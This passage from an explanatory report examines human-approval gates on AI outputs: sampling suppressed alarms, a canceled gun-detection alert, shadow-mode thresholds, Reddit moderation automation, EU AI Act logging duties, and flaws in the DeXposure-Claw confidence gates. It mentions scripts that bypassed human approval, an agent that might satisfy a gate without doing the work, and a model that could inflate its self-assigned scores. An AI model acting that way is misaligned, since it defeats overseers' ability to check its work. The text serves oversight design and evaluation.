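Engineers also need to check that no path leads around the gate. Soni used a program to search all 291 reachable states of a simplified model and found no bypass. On a deliberately broken version, the search found the bypass in four steps, which is evidence that the search works. Real software has many more paths than the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an approval queue that was supposed to hold certain decisions for a human, but an audit found scripts that skipped the approval whenever a required component was missing.

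### Sampling suppressed outputs

People usually discover that a released alarm was false when somebody responds to it. Nobody responds to a suppressed alarm, so a gate can suppress real alarms and still appear to work well for months. The operator therefore has to log every suppressed output and review a random sample.

Suppose a gate suppresses 20,000 alarms in a year. Reviewers examine 300 of them, chosen at random, and find that none was real. If a share r of the suppressed alarms were real, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − r)^300. That chance falls to 5% when:

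r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Even if the sample contains no real alarms, the 95% upper bound on their share is about 1%, so up to about 200 of the 20,000 could still be missed emergencies. Lowering the bound to 20 missed emergencies would take nearly 3,000 reviews.

Jarmak recommends that reviewers look where the gate is most likely to be wrong. This finds misses faster, but reviewers must then weight the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 alarms scored just below the threshold. Reviewers examine 150 of these and find three real emergencies, then examine 150 of the other 19,000 and find none. The best estimate is 3/150 × 1,000 = 20 missed emergencies. Treating all 300 as one random sample would give 200, ten times too many. This approach leaves more uncertainty about the other 19,000 alarms, which could still include up to about 375 misses even though reviewers found none in the 150 they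 examined.

An operator can also work backwards from known emergencies. A hospital could list every cardiac arrest in a year and check what the gate did in the minutes before each one. This measures the miss rate directly and finds emergencies for which the detector never proposed an alarm. It works only if someone records the emergencies independently of the gated system.

### A canceled alert in Baltimore County

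A correct human review does not always stop the response to a false alert. In October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was reportedly holding a bag of chips. According to news reports, the school system's security staff reviewed the alert, found no gun and canceled it. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, had the alert reported to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police handcuffed the student and found no weapon.

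The human check reportedly reached the right answer, but the alert had already gone to someone who could act on it. One remedy is to withhold the alert from everyone else until the review is over, which would delay the response if the gun were real. Another is to send the alert at once, send any cancellation to every recipient, and phone those who do not acknowledge the cancellation. The second seems better in an emergency where seconds matter, as long as recipients know a review is under way.

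If the log had ended at "canceled", this case would have looked like a success. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. An alert's log should therefore show who received the alert, who received the cancellation, and what each recipient did.

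### Whether a supervisor can act on what they see

Supervisors may also stop paying attention. Alarm fatigue is one reason. In the San Francisco intensive care units, an alarm sounded about every eight minutes at each bed. Approval requests can become just as routine. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the software testers failed to reject a clearly dangerous command.

Even a low false-alarm rate can overload reviewers if the system checks enough cases. As Jarmak points out, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false flags per million harmless actions. If each takes five minutes to review, that is about 830 hours of work, or a month's work for five people. An operator should do this calculation before choosing a threshold, since an overloaded reviewer may approve everything.

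Some changes to the review screen seem to help people review AI advice critically. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which features that made them think before accepting AI advice reduced excessive trust in it, but explanations did not. In five other experiments, people checked AI advice more carefully when checking was easier or more was at stake. None of this research tested emergency alarms, where an extra step also adds delay.

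Jarmak suggests that a request for a decision should state what is at stake, ask a question the person can answer in one line, list the options, give a recommendation and explain why the system cannot decide. The same book also advises asking for an independent judgment before revealing the recommendation. A screen can do both by showing the evidence first and the recommendation after the reviewer has answered.

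Better screens may not be enough if the supervisor's job is impossible. Green's 2022 review compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. As Jarmak summarizes it, Green concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight functions the policies assigned them. Such a policy can make matters worse by legitimizing the system and shifting blame to a person with little control over it.

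That conclusion applies more strongly in some settings than in others. A programmer reviewing a code change can read exactly what changed, run tests and postpone the decision, which is much more than a driver can do in the last second before a collision.

Jarmak uses four conditions from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues to judge whether an approval step can have any effect. Cases already described illustrate how each can fail:

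| Condition | What the person needs | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to stop or change the action | School security canceled the gun alert, but police still came |
| Epistemic access | The relevant evidence, in time to use it | The pilots of Flight 447 got no clear message that their airspeed readings disagreed |
| Self-control | The freedom and time to use their own judgment | Nurses in San Francisco faced alarms every few minutes |
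| Fitting intentions | The intention and readiness to do the job | The operator of Uber's test car was streaming a television show |

The framework has no experimental validation, so meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee good oversight. But failing the first condition alone makes an approval step useless. Operators can test that condition by rejecting a proposed action in a safe copy of the system and checking that the rejection blocks every route to that action. They can test the other three by occasionally planting a case that the reviewer ought to reject.

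### Trying a threshold in shadow mode

Logs can also help improve the gate. In shadow mode, the gate evaluates real cases and logs its decisions without affecting what happens. People work as before, so engineers can see how the cases it would have blocked turned out. Once the gate is live, engineers lose this evidence for many blocked actions because they can't observe what those actions would have done.

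Wu and colleagues specify the following procedure for ClinGuard:

1. Start with a cautious confidence threshold, such as 0.9, and carry out none of the agent's proposals.
2. Collect at least a few hundred cases for each type of task and hospital unit.
3. Have clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample, with extra cases from near the threshold.
4. Choose a threshold that balances missed problems against the number of alerts, and record the reasons.
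5. Go live with a human approving each action, and return to shadow mode if staff override the gate too often.
6. Repeat the procedure after any major change to the task, the rules or the AI model.

A few hundred cases can show whether a threshold would give staff too many alerts. They show much less about rare errors, since the true error rate could still be about 1% even if 300 cases contain no errors. Wu and colleagues describe this number of cases as a working minimum that nobody has validated.

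Before changing a rule, engineers must rerun stored cases with the new version. Someone then reviews every case it would newly block, and a named person must approve any it would newly allow. The system also triggers a review if the gate starts approving everything without a recent rule change. The agent may simply have learned the hospital's procedures, or it may have learned to satisfy the gate without doing the work properly.

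ClinGuard has not yet run in shadow mode on live data. In laboratory tests, it caught 91% of the faults that the researchers planted in artificial patient records and 87% of those they planted in records based on real patients. The researchers derived the faults from the gate's own rules, which probably made them easier to catch. The gate approved none of 674 test transactions, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the tests don't measure how often it would block a correct referral in a hospital with complete records.

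### Automating where past decisions held up

After shadow mode, an operator can use the log to decide which outputs no longer need human approval. Each type of action needs its own record, because hundreds of successful service restarts are little evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. The record should also include any changes reviewers made. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting the same error. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat that error every time if it worked alone.

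O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tested a gate of this kind on past content-moderation decisions at Reddit, where both work. Each Reddit community has its own rules. For each decision by a moderation model, a second AI model judged whether those rules supported it and whether they could equally have supported the opposite, which would make the decision ambiguous. The standard setting allows automation only in communities with at least 25 decisions, where the rules supported at least 90% of them and no more than 15% were ambiguous. All other communities keep human review.

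The researchers tried several settings on 109,186 decisions from 270 communities:

| Setting | Minimum supported | Maximum ambiguous | Communities automated | Unsupported decisions among those automated | Reported risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 20% | 84.7% | 3.08% | 57.1% |
| Standard | 90% | 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% | 64.9% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 62.7% | 2.36% | 75.7% |

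The reported 64.9% reduction in risk seems to count every decision sent to a human as harmless. The share of unsupported decisions fell by only about half, from 5.66% without the gate to about 2.7% among automated decisions with it. With the standard setting, unsupported automated decisions make up about 2.1% of all decisions (0.774 × 2.76%). All three reported reductions fit this calculation if the starting rate was about 6.1%, slightly above the stated 5.66%. Human moderators also make mistakes, so the true reduction in risk is probably smaller than 64.9%.

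The minimum of 25 decisions is also low. A community where the rules supported only 85% of automated decisions would still reach the 90% mark in about a quarter of 25-decision samples. The study seems to have used the same decisions to select the communities and to measure their error rates, so some communities probably passed by luck and would do worse on later decisions. Reddit has not used the gate in live moderation.

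Ambiguous decisions excluded more communities than unsupported decisions did. Raising the required share of supported decisions from 85% to 90% excluded no additional communities. Clearer rules can reduce ambiguity. The researchers audited the same 37,286 decisions from one large community, AskReddit, twice, first with only the titles of its rules and then with the full text. The share of ambiguous decisions fell from 18.2% to 7.4%.

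The study also suggests that not every human override should be treated as a model error. In about 81% of 6,760 disagreements between the moderation model and human moderators, the second model judged that the rules supported the first model's decision. The 81% is uncertain because the second model's judgments matched people's ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.66 on 30 cases). The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyze overrides and use the patterns to update their models and rules. But an override can mean that the model was wrong, that the reviewer was wrong or that the rule was unclear, and each calls for a different fix. Logging the reviewer's reason makes it possible to tell which one applies.

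### Logging and oversight duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, lists similar items as minimum requirements without mentioning that they apply only to remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, the article does not explicitly require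 a record of suppressed outputs or of a reviewer's reasons. An operator who wants to estimate missed emergencies may therefore need to log more than the law specifies.

Under Article 14 on human oversight, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes it, the people in charge should understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly and be able to disregard, override or stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much. Stop buttons are fairly easy to test, but it is much harder to verify that a tired supervisor remains aware of their own bias, and Green's review gives reason to doubt that a written duty will keep supervisors aware.

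These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates are now:

- December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and the sorting of emergency calls
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

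Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs, for at least six months according to BAUER GROUP's guide. That may be enough to investigate a single accident, but a gate that guards against an emergency expected once every few years needs a much longer record.

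## A complete gated system under test

DeXposure-Claw, which monitors credit risk in decentralized finance, has input checks, a confidence score, two thresholds, a safe mode and a log. Shu and colleagues published its formulas and test results, so anyone can work out how the gates should behave and compare that with how they behaved in the tests.

### From exposure data to a ticket

Decentralized finance consists of programs, called protocols, that lend, trade or hold digital assets without a bank. Protocols issue tokens, which other protocols hold as collateral or reserves. *DeXposure-FM* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines one protocol's credit exposure to another as the value of the second protocol's tokens held by the first. In the paper's example, a user deposits the cryptocurrency ether with a protocol called Lido and receives a token in return. Another program wraps this token in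 a more convenient one, which the user deposits with a third protocol, Pendle. If Lido's token loses value, the loss passes through the wrapper to holders of Pendle's tokens.

Such losses can spread fast. The collapse of the Terra/Luna tokens in May 2022 erased $40 billion in under 48 hours. DeXposure-Claw advises a financial supervisor, such as a regulator, on which protocols need attention. It runs once a week, in four stages:

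1. A forecasting model, DeXposure-FM, predicts the network of exposures 1, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead and simulates 50 versions of each forecast.
2. Fixed rules calculate five statistics of the predicted network, such as how concentrated it is. They raise an alert if a statistic is more than two standard deviations from its average over the past 42 weeks. The system also estimates the damage from five imagined shocks, such as the failure of the largest protocol.
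3. A language model reads this evidence and drafts tickets. A ticket names the protocols at risk, gives a severity level and cites the evidence.
4. Two gates decide whether the system may release intervention-level tickets.

The prompt sets no minimum score for the two milder severity levels, Monitor and Investigate, but it restricts the intervention levels. For Recommend-Reduce, the model must rate the overall risk as elevated or critical and give the protocol a risk score of at least 0.75. Contingency requires a critical overall risk and a score of at least 0.90. The model assigns these scores itself, so the rule works only if the model doesn't inflate them.

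Each released ticket includes the evidence, the model's reasons and the state of both gates, so a supervisor can trace a recommendation back to the figures it is based on. The system never trades or intervenes by itself.

### How the two gates work

The data-quality gate uses a score that Shu and colleagues call data health. It is the average of four checks, each scored from 0 (bad) to 1 (good):

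data health = (freshness + missingness + topology + discrepancy) / 4

Topology is the pattern of connections between protocols. The fourth check, "discrepancy", appears in the appendix as "discontinuity", which could mean a sudden jump in the data rather than a conflict between records. If data health falls below 0.7, the system enters safe mode but still releases the milder tickets, its alerts and the results of the imagined shocks.

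The confidence gate starts with a score for each alert:

confidence = data health × 1 / (1 + CV) × 1 / (1 + log(1 + h))

CV, the coefficient of variation, measures how much the 50 simulated versions disagree, from 0 for full agreement up to a cap of 1. The last factor lowers confidence as h, the number of weeks ahead, increases. For a one-week forecast with a data health of 0.9 and a CV of 0.25, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ 0.43, taking "log" to be the natural logarithm. The gate averages the confidence of all the week's alerts and blocks every intervention-level ticket if the average is below 0.6.

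The gate uses one average for the whole week, so it cannot release a well-supported ticket while holding back a weak one. The score measures how stable the forecast of a network-wide statistic is, so it does not show whether a ticket about particular protocols is right. Fifty simulations can forecast very similar increases in network concentration without indicating which protocol will lose money.

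The formula for ranking tickets has a similar limitation. It multiplies a severity weight by the week's average confidence and the average loss in the imagined shocks. Both averages are the same for every ticket in a given week, so the ranking depends only on severity.

### Twenty-nine weeks of tickets

The main test covered 29 weeks of 2025. A target counted as correct if it was among the top 5% of protocols by dollars of exposure lost over the following four weeks. About 283 protocols qualified each week.

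This standard keeps tiny protocols from dominating the results, but it favors large ones, since a small dip at a large protocol can exceed the total loss of a small one. It also labels some protocols "stressed" even in calm weeks. A correct target is therefore one of the month's biggest losers, but there may have been no emergency, and intervening might not have helped.

The table compares the main versions. The language model is Claude Opus 4.7.

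| Version | Weeks with interventions | False-intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no forecast | 0 of 29 | undefined |
| Language model, no forecast | 0 of 29 | undefined |
| Fixed rules with forecast | 0 of 29 | undefined |
| Fixed rules with forecast, confidence gate removed | not reported | 0.429 |
| Language model with forecast, no gate | 17 of 29 | 0.448 |
| Language model with forecast and gate | 16 of 29 | 0.437 |

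Adding the gate to the language-model version hardly changed the result. The 95% uncertainty range was 0.293 to 0.601 without the gate and 0.282 to 0.592 with it.

Both rates probably also understate the problem. They are averages over all 29 weeks, and weeks without interventions seem to count as zero, because one table gives a rate of 0.000 for versions that never intervened. If so, in the weeks when the system did intervene, an average of about 76% of targets were wrong without the gate (0.448 × 29/17) and 79% with it (0.437 × 29/16).

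Shu and colleagues also tried two other language models:

| Language model | False-intervention rate without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.448 | 0.437 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.379 | 0.374 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.155 | 0.190 |

With Gemini, the rate was higher with the gate than without it. A gate that closes for a whole week can only lower this average, because a week with no interventions adds zero. The rise must therefore have another cause, most likely that Gemini wrote different tickets in the two tests.

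This system's drafts vary widely from run to run. The researchers had the model draft each week's tickets three times from the same evidence and measured how far the targets and severity levels overlapped, with 1 meaning identical drafts. The gated Opus version averaged only 0.435. A fall from 0.448 to 0.437 could easily come from this variation.

This disagreement might make a better confidence score than the gate's current score, since it concerns the tickets themselves. For example, the gate could release an intervention only if all three drafts name the same protocol at that level. Shu and colleagues measured the overlap but did not use it in a gate, so how well it would block wrong interventions is unknown.

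### A threshold out of reach

In the version with fixed rules, by contrast, there were no interventions in 29 weeks with the confidence gate on, while the false-intervention rate was 0.429 with it off. Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that the confidence gate provides safety on clean data.

The published formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the gate can never open. Suppose that the data are perfect and all 50 simulations agree, so that data health is 1 and CV is 0. Only the last factor then lowers the score. The table gives the highest confidence an alert can reach, calculated from the formula:

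| Weeks ahead | Natural logarithm | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Average of one alert at each | 0.39 | 0.59 |

In most programming languages, "log" means the natural logarithm. With that reading, no alert can reach 0.6, so no average of alerts can either, and the gate would block every intervention, however strong the evidence. This exactly matches the result for the fixed rules.

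It does not match the language-model version, which still intervened in 16 weeks with the gate in place. Shu and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. The program may use base-10 logarithms, calculate confidence differently for the language model, or let tickets through in weeks with no alerts, when there is nothing to average. Each ticket records the state of both gates, so the system's logs should show which explanation is right.

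Base-10 logarithms would make the gate usable, but more signs of danger would then make an intervention less likely. A one-week alert could score up to 0.77 and open the gate on its own. If the statistics for 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead then raised alerts too, the average would fall to at most 0.59 and the gate would close.

The penalty for distance also makes early warning harder. In a separate test on past crises, a simple monitor gave its first warning five weeks before the collapses of Terra/Luna and the exchange FTX, and four weeks before the failure of Silicon Valley Bank disrupted the digital dollar USDC. A regulator could use a month's notice, but a four-week alert cannot reach 0.6 with either logarithm.

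One repair is to divide each score by the highest value possible for its forecast distance. That leaves data health / (1 + CV), which can reach 1 at any distance. With a data health of 0.8, an alert would then pass the 0.6 threshold if its CV were at most one third. The threshold itself would still be a guess until engineers compared past scores with outcomes.

Engineers can find this kind of fault without a trial by giving a gate the best and worst inputs it could receive. If the verdict is the same for both, the gate does nothing useful. With natural logarithms, the confidence gate stays shut at any threshold above 0.59. When data health is at least 0.7, the lowest possible confidence is about 0.10 (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.28), so at any threshold below that, the confidence gate would never close on data that had passed the data-health gate.

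The formula also makes the data-quality gate redundant, as long as both gates follow the published formulas. Confidence can be at most 0.77 times data health, even with base-10 logarithms. When data health drops to 0.7, confidence is at most 0.54, and the confidence gate has already closed.

### What the data-quality gate did with damaged data

To test the data-quality gate separately, Shu and colleagues switched off the confidence gate and damaged the data in four ways. They ran the version with fixed rules on the same 29 weeks. In the table, "connections" are the exposures between protocols, and "features" are facts about each protocol, such as the value of the assets it holds.

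| Damage | Average data health | Interventions and false rate, gate off | Interventions and false rate, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of connections and features | 0.587 | 57 (0.510) | 0 (undefined) |
| 90% of connections | 0.637 | 58 (0.441) | 0 (undefined) |
| 90% of features | 0.755 | 5 (0.267) | 5 (0.267) |
| 80% of connections and features | 0.751 | 24 (0.541) | 25 (0.400) |

In the first two tests, the gate closed every week and stopped every intervention. If the false rate of 0.510 applies to all the interventions, about 28 of the 57 were correct, so the gate blocked roughly as many correct interventions as wrong ones. That may still be the right policy, because a correct recommendation is hard to defend when 90% of the data are missing, and the supervisor still gets the milder tickets.

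In the last two tests, the gate never closed, so the system could still recommend interventions when 80% of the connections and 80% of the features were gone. The false rate was 0.400 with the gate enabled and 0.541 without it. Shu and colleagues include this drop in the range of improvements they credit to the gate, but the gate stayed open all 29 weeks, so it cannot have caused the drop. The difference is probably due to variation between runs.

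The number of interventions depended heavily on the type of damage. There were only five when 90% of the features were damaged, but 58 when 90% of the connections were missing. A network that has lost most of its connections probably produces monitor readings similar to those of a collapsing network.

A real crash, in which exposures vanish and values jump, could also trigger the topology and discontinuity checks meant for bad data and close the gate. Shu and colleagues ran the fixed rules on the three past crises and counted 73 to 98 alerts with all four forecast distances, compared with 19 to 23 with only the four-week forecast. They report zero false interventions in both cases, but not the number of interventions or the data-health scores. If the confidence gate was on, the published formula implies no interventions occurred.

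### Average, minimum or product

The gate stayed open partly because it averages its four checks. If one check scores 0 and the other three score 1, the average is 0.75, still above the threshold of 0.7. Entirely stale data can therefore pass because they are complete and consistent.

Two common alternatives are to take the lowest score or to multiply the scores together. The table applies a threshold of 0.7 to all three methods:

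| Scores of the four checks | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, open | 0, closed | 0, closed |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.65 | 0.91, open | 0.65, closed | 0.65, closed |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90, open | 0.90, open | 0.66, closed |
| 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72, open | 0.72, open | 0.27, closed |

Averaging works well for checks that measure the same thing, because their errors can cancel out, but these four measure different things, and complete data don't make up for outdated data. Adding checks makes the problem worse. If one check scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.67 with three checks, which closes the gate, but 0.90 with ten, which leaves it open.

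Taking the minimum catches any single failure but, like other hard rules, causes more false blocks as checks are added. It also misses combinations of small problems, as in the last row.

The product of the check scores drops after a single failure or several small ones, but its threshold is harder to interpret. Four checks with equal scores must each score about 0.91 for the product to reach 0.7. With a fifth check, each would need about 0.93, so engineers would have to reset the threshold every time they added a check.

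A sensible compromise for a system like this is to keep the average and add a minimum score for each check. The gate might require an average of at least 0.7 and no score below 0.5. It would then stay open despite minor faults but close if any check failed badly. The right minimum may differ between checks, since week-old data might be acceptable even if having only half the connections is not.

Changing how the scores combine might not have been enough here. Damaging the connections as well as the features lowered the data health score from 0.755 to 0.587, a drop of 0.168. If the two kinds of damage have additive effects, adding that drop to the 0.637 for damaged connections alone gives a score of roughly 0.805 for undamaged data.

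By this estimate, damaging 90% of the features lowered the average by only 0.05, a total drop of 0.20 across the four checks. Even if one check had started at 1 and accounted for the whole drop, it would still have scored 0.8, too high for the minimum rule to close the gate, so the checks themselves were too insensitive. They also seem to react abruptly, since the score fell from 0.751 with 80% of both kinds of data damaged to 0.587 with 90%.

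The estimate also casts doubt on a stricter threshold of 0.85 that Shu and colleagues tried. That gate blocked every intervention in all four tests, but if undamaged data score only about 0.805, it would block every intervention on good data too. A fair test of a strict gate has to include undamaged data and show that the gate allows interventions on it.

### Two tickets about the same protocols

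One example from the gated language-model version is dated March 24, 2025. The largest protocol in the forecast, identified only as number 2786, had an exposure of $9.35 billion. The language model without the forecast gave it a risk score of 0.62 and recommended investigating. The version with the forecast gave it 0.88 and recommended reducing exposure. According to its output, the protocol's failure would destroy 18.67% of the network's total exposure and leave 84 other protocols in distress. All three protocols it named for reduction ended up among the month's biggest losers.

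Five weeks later, the system again recommended reducing exposure to three of the largest protocols, including 2786 and one other from the March ticket. This time it cited a possible loss of 22.14% if the top protocol failed. None of the three was among the biggest losers, most of which were smaller protocols.

The model's reasoning was much the same both times, and it seems to have treated a large consequence as a high probability. Imagining a protocol's failure can show how much damage it would do, but not how likely it is. In almost any week, the largest protocol would do the most damage if it failed, so this evidence can almost always support an intervention.

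Neither gate could catch this mistake, because the data were sound and the confidence score measures the stability of the forecast. Checking the citations would not have helped either, because the language model cited real evidence in every ticket the researchers assessed. A more useful rule would require separate evidence that a protocol's own condition is getting worse before the system can recommend an intervention.

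The April ticket also shows that a wrong recommendation can be persuasive. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, had the list of actual losers when it graded the tickets for quality from 1 to 5. It noted that none of the April targets was on the list but still gave the ticket a 3, praising its specific figures and plausible reasoning. The correct March ticket got a 4. Across all the weeks, higher grades correlated only weakly with fewer false interventions (0.31). A human supervisor would have to judge such a ticket without knowing the outcome.

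### Do the gates make the system safe?

Shu and colleagues conclude that the gates and human review make intervention safe, and that the choice of language model affects efficiency rather than safety. They report high false-intervention rates and say the system does not replace cautious rules. They also acknowledge that, on clean data, the gate's effect on overall ticket quality was indistinguishable from noise.

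Their results give little support to the claim about gates. In the fixed-rule version, the gates stopped over-action completely, but apparently by making intervention impossible. In the language-model version, which they recommend, the gate changed the false-intervention rate by 0.035 or less with each of the three models. Switching from Opus to Gemini had a much larger effect, lowering the rate by about 0.25, although Shu and colleagues point out that Gemini did this by intervening far less and that its tickets were worse overall.

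The forecast mattered even more. Without it, the same Opus model never intervened, and its March output said that no protocol met the 0.75 threshold "without forward-looking signals". The forecast helped the system find more of the protocols that later lost money, with about the same share of correct targets. To keep that benefit and avoid most of the harm, a designer could let the forecast support only Monitor and Investigate tickets.

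The claim about human review is untested, because no human supervisor took part. If about three-quarters of the intervention targets are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything will often intervene when they shouldn't, and one who notices the errors may start rejecting everything, including the correct warnings. A trial could give regulators real tickets from past weeks, some right and some wrong, and record what they decide with and without seeing the gate's verdict.

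The tests also lack a false-block rate, although one would be easy to calculate. The system only gives advice, so blocking a ticket does not hide what happened to the protocol afterwards. According to Shu and colleagues, the released logs contain the language model's output for every test week. Researchers could run the ungated drafts through the gate and count how many correct and incorrect interventions it stops. Using the same drafts with and without the gate would also remove the random variation that makes 0.448 and 0.437 so hard to compare.

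The miss rate is harder to measure. The gated Opus version's tickets, at all severity levels, covered only 1.2% of the protocols that counted as stressed. But the system named only about six protocols a week out of some 283, so even perfect choices would have covered only about 2%. A better measure would start from a short list of real crises and check whether the system issued an intervention-level ticket in time. It would also need more frequent data, since a collapse like Terra/Luna's could happen entirely between two weekly runs.
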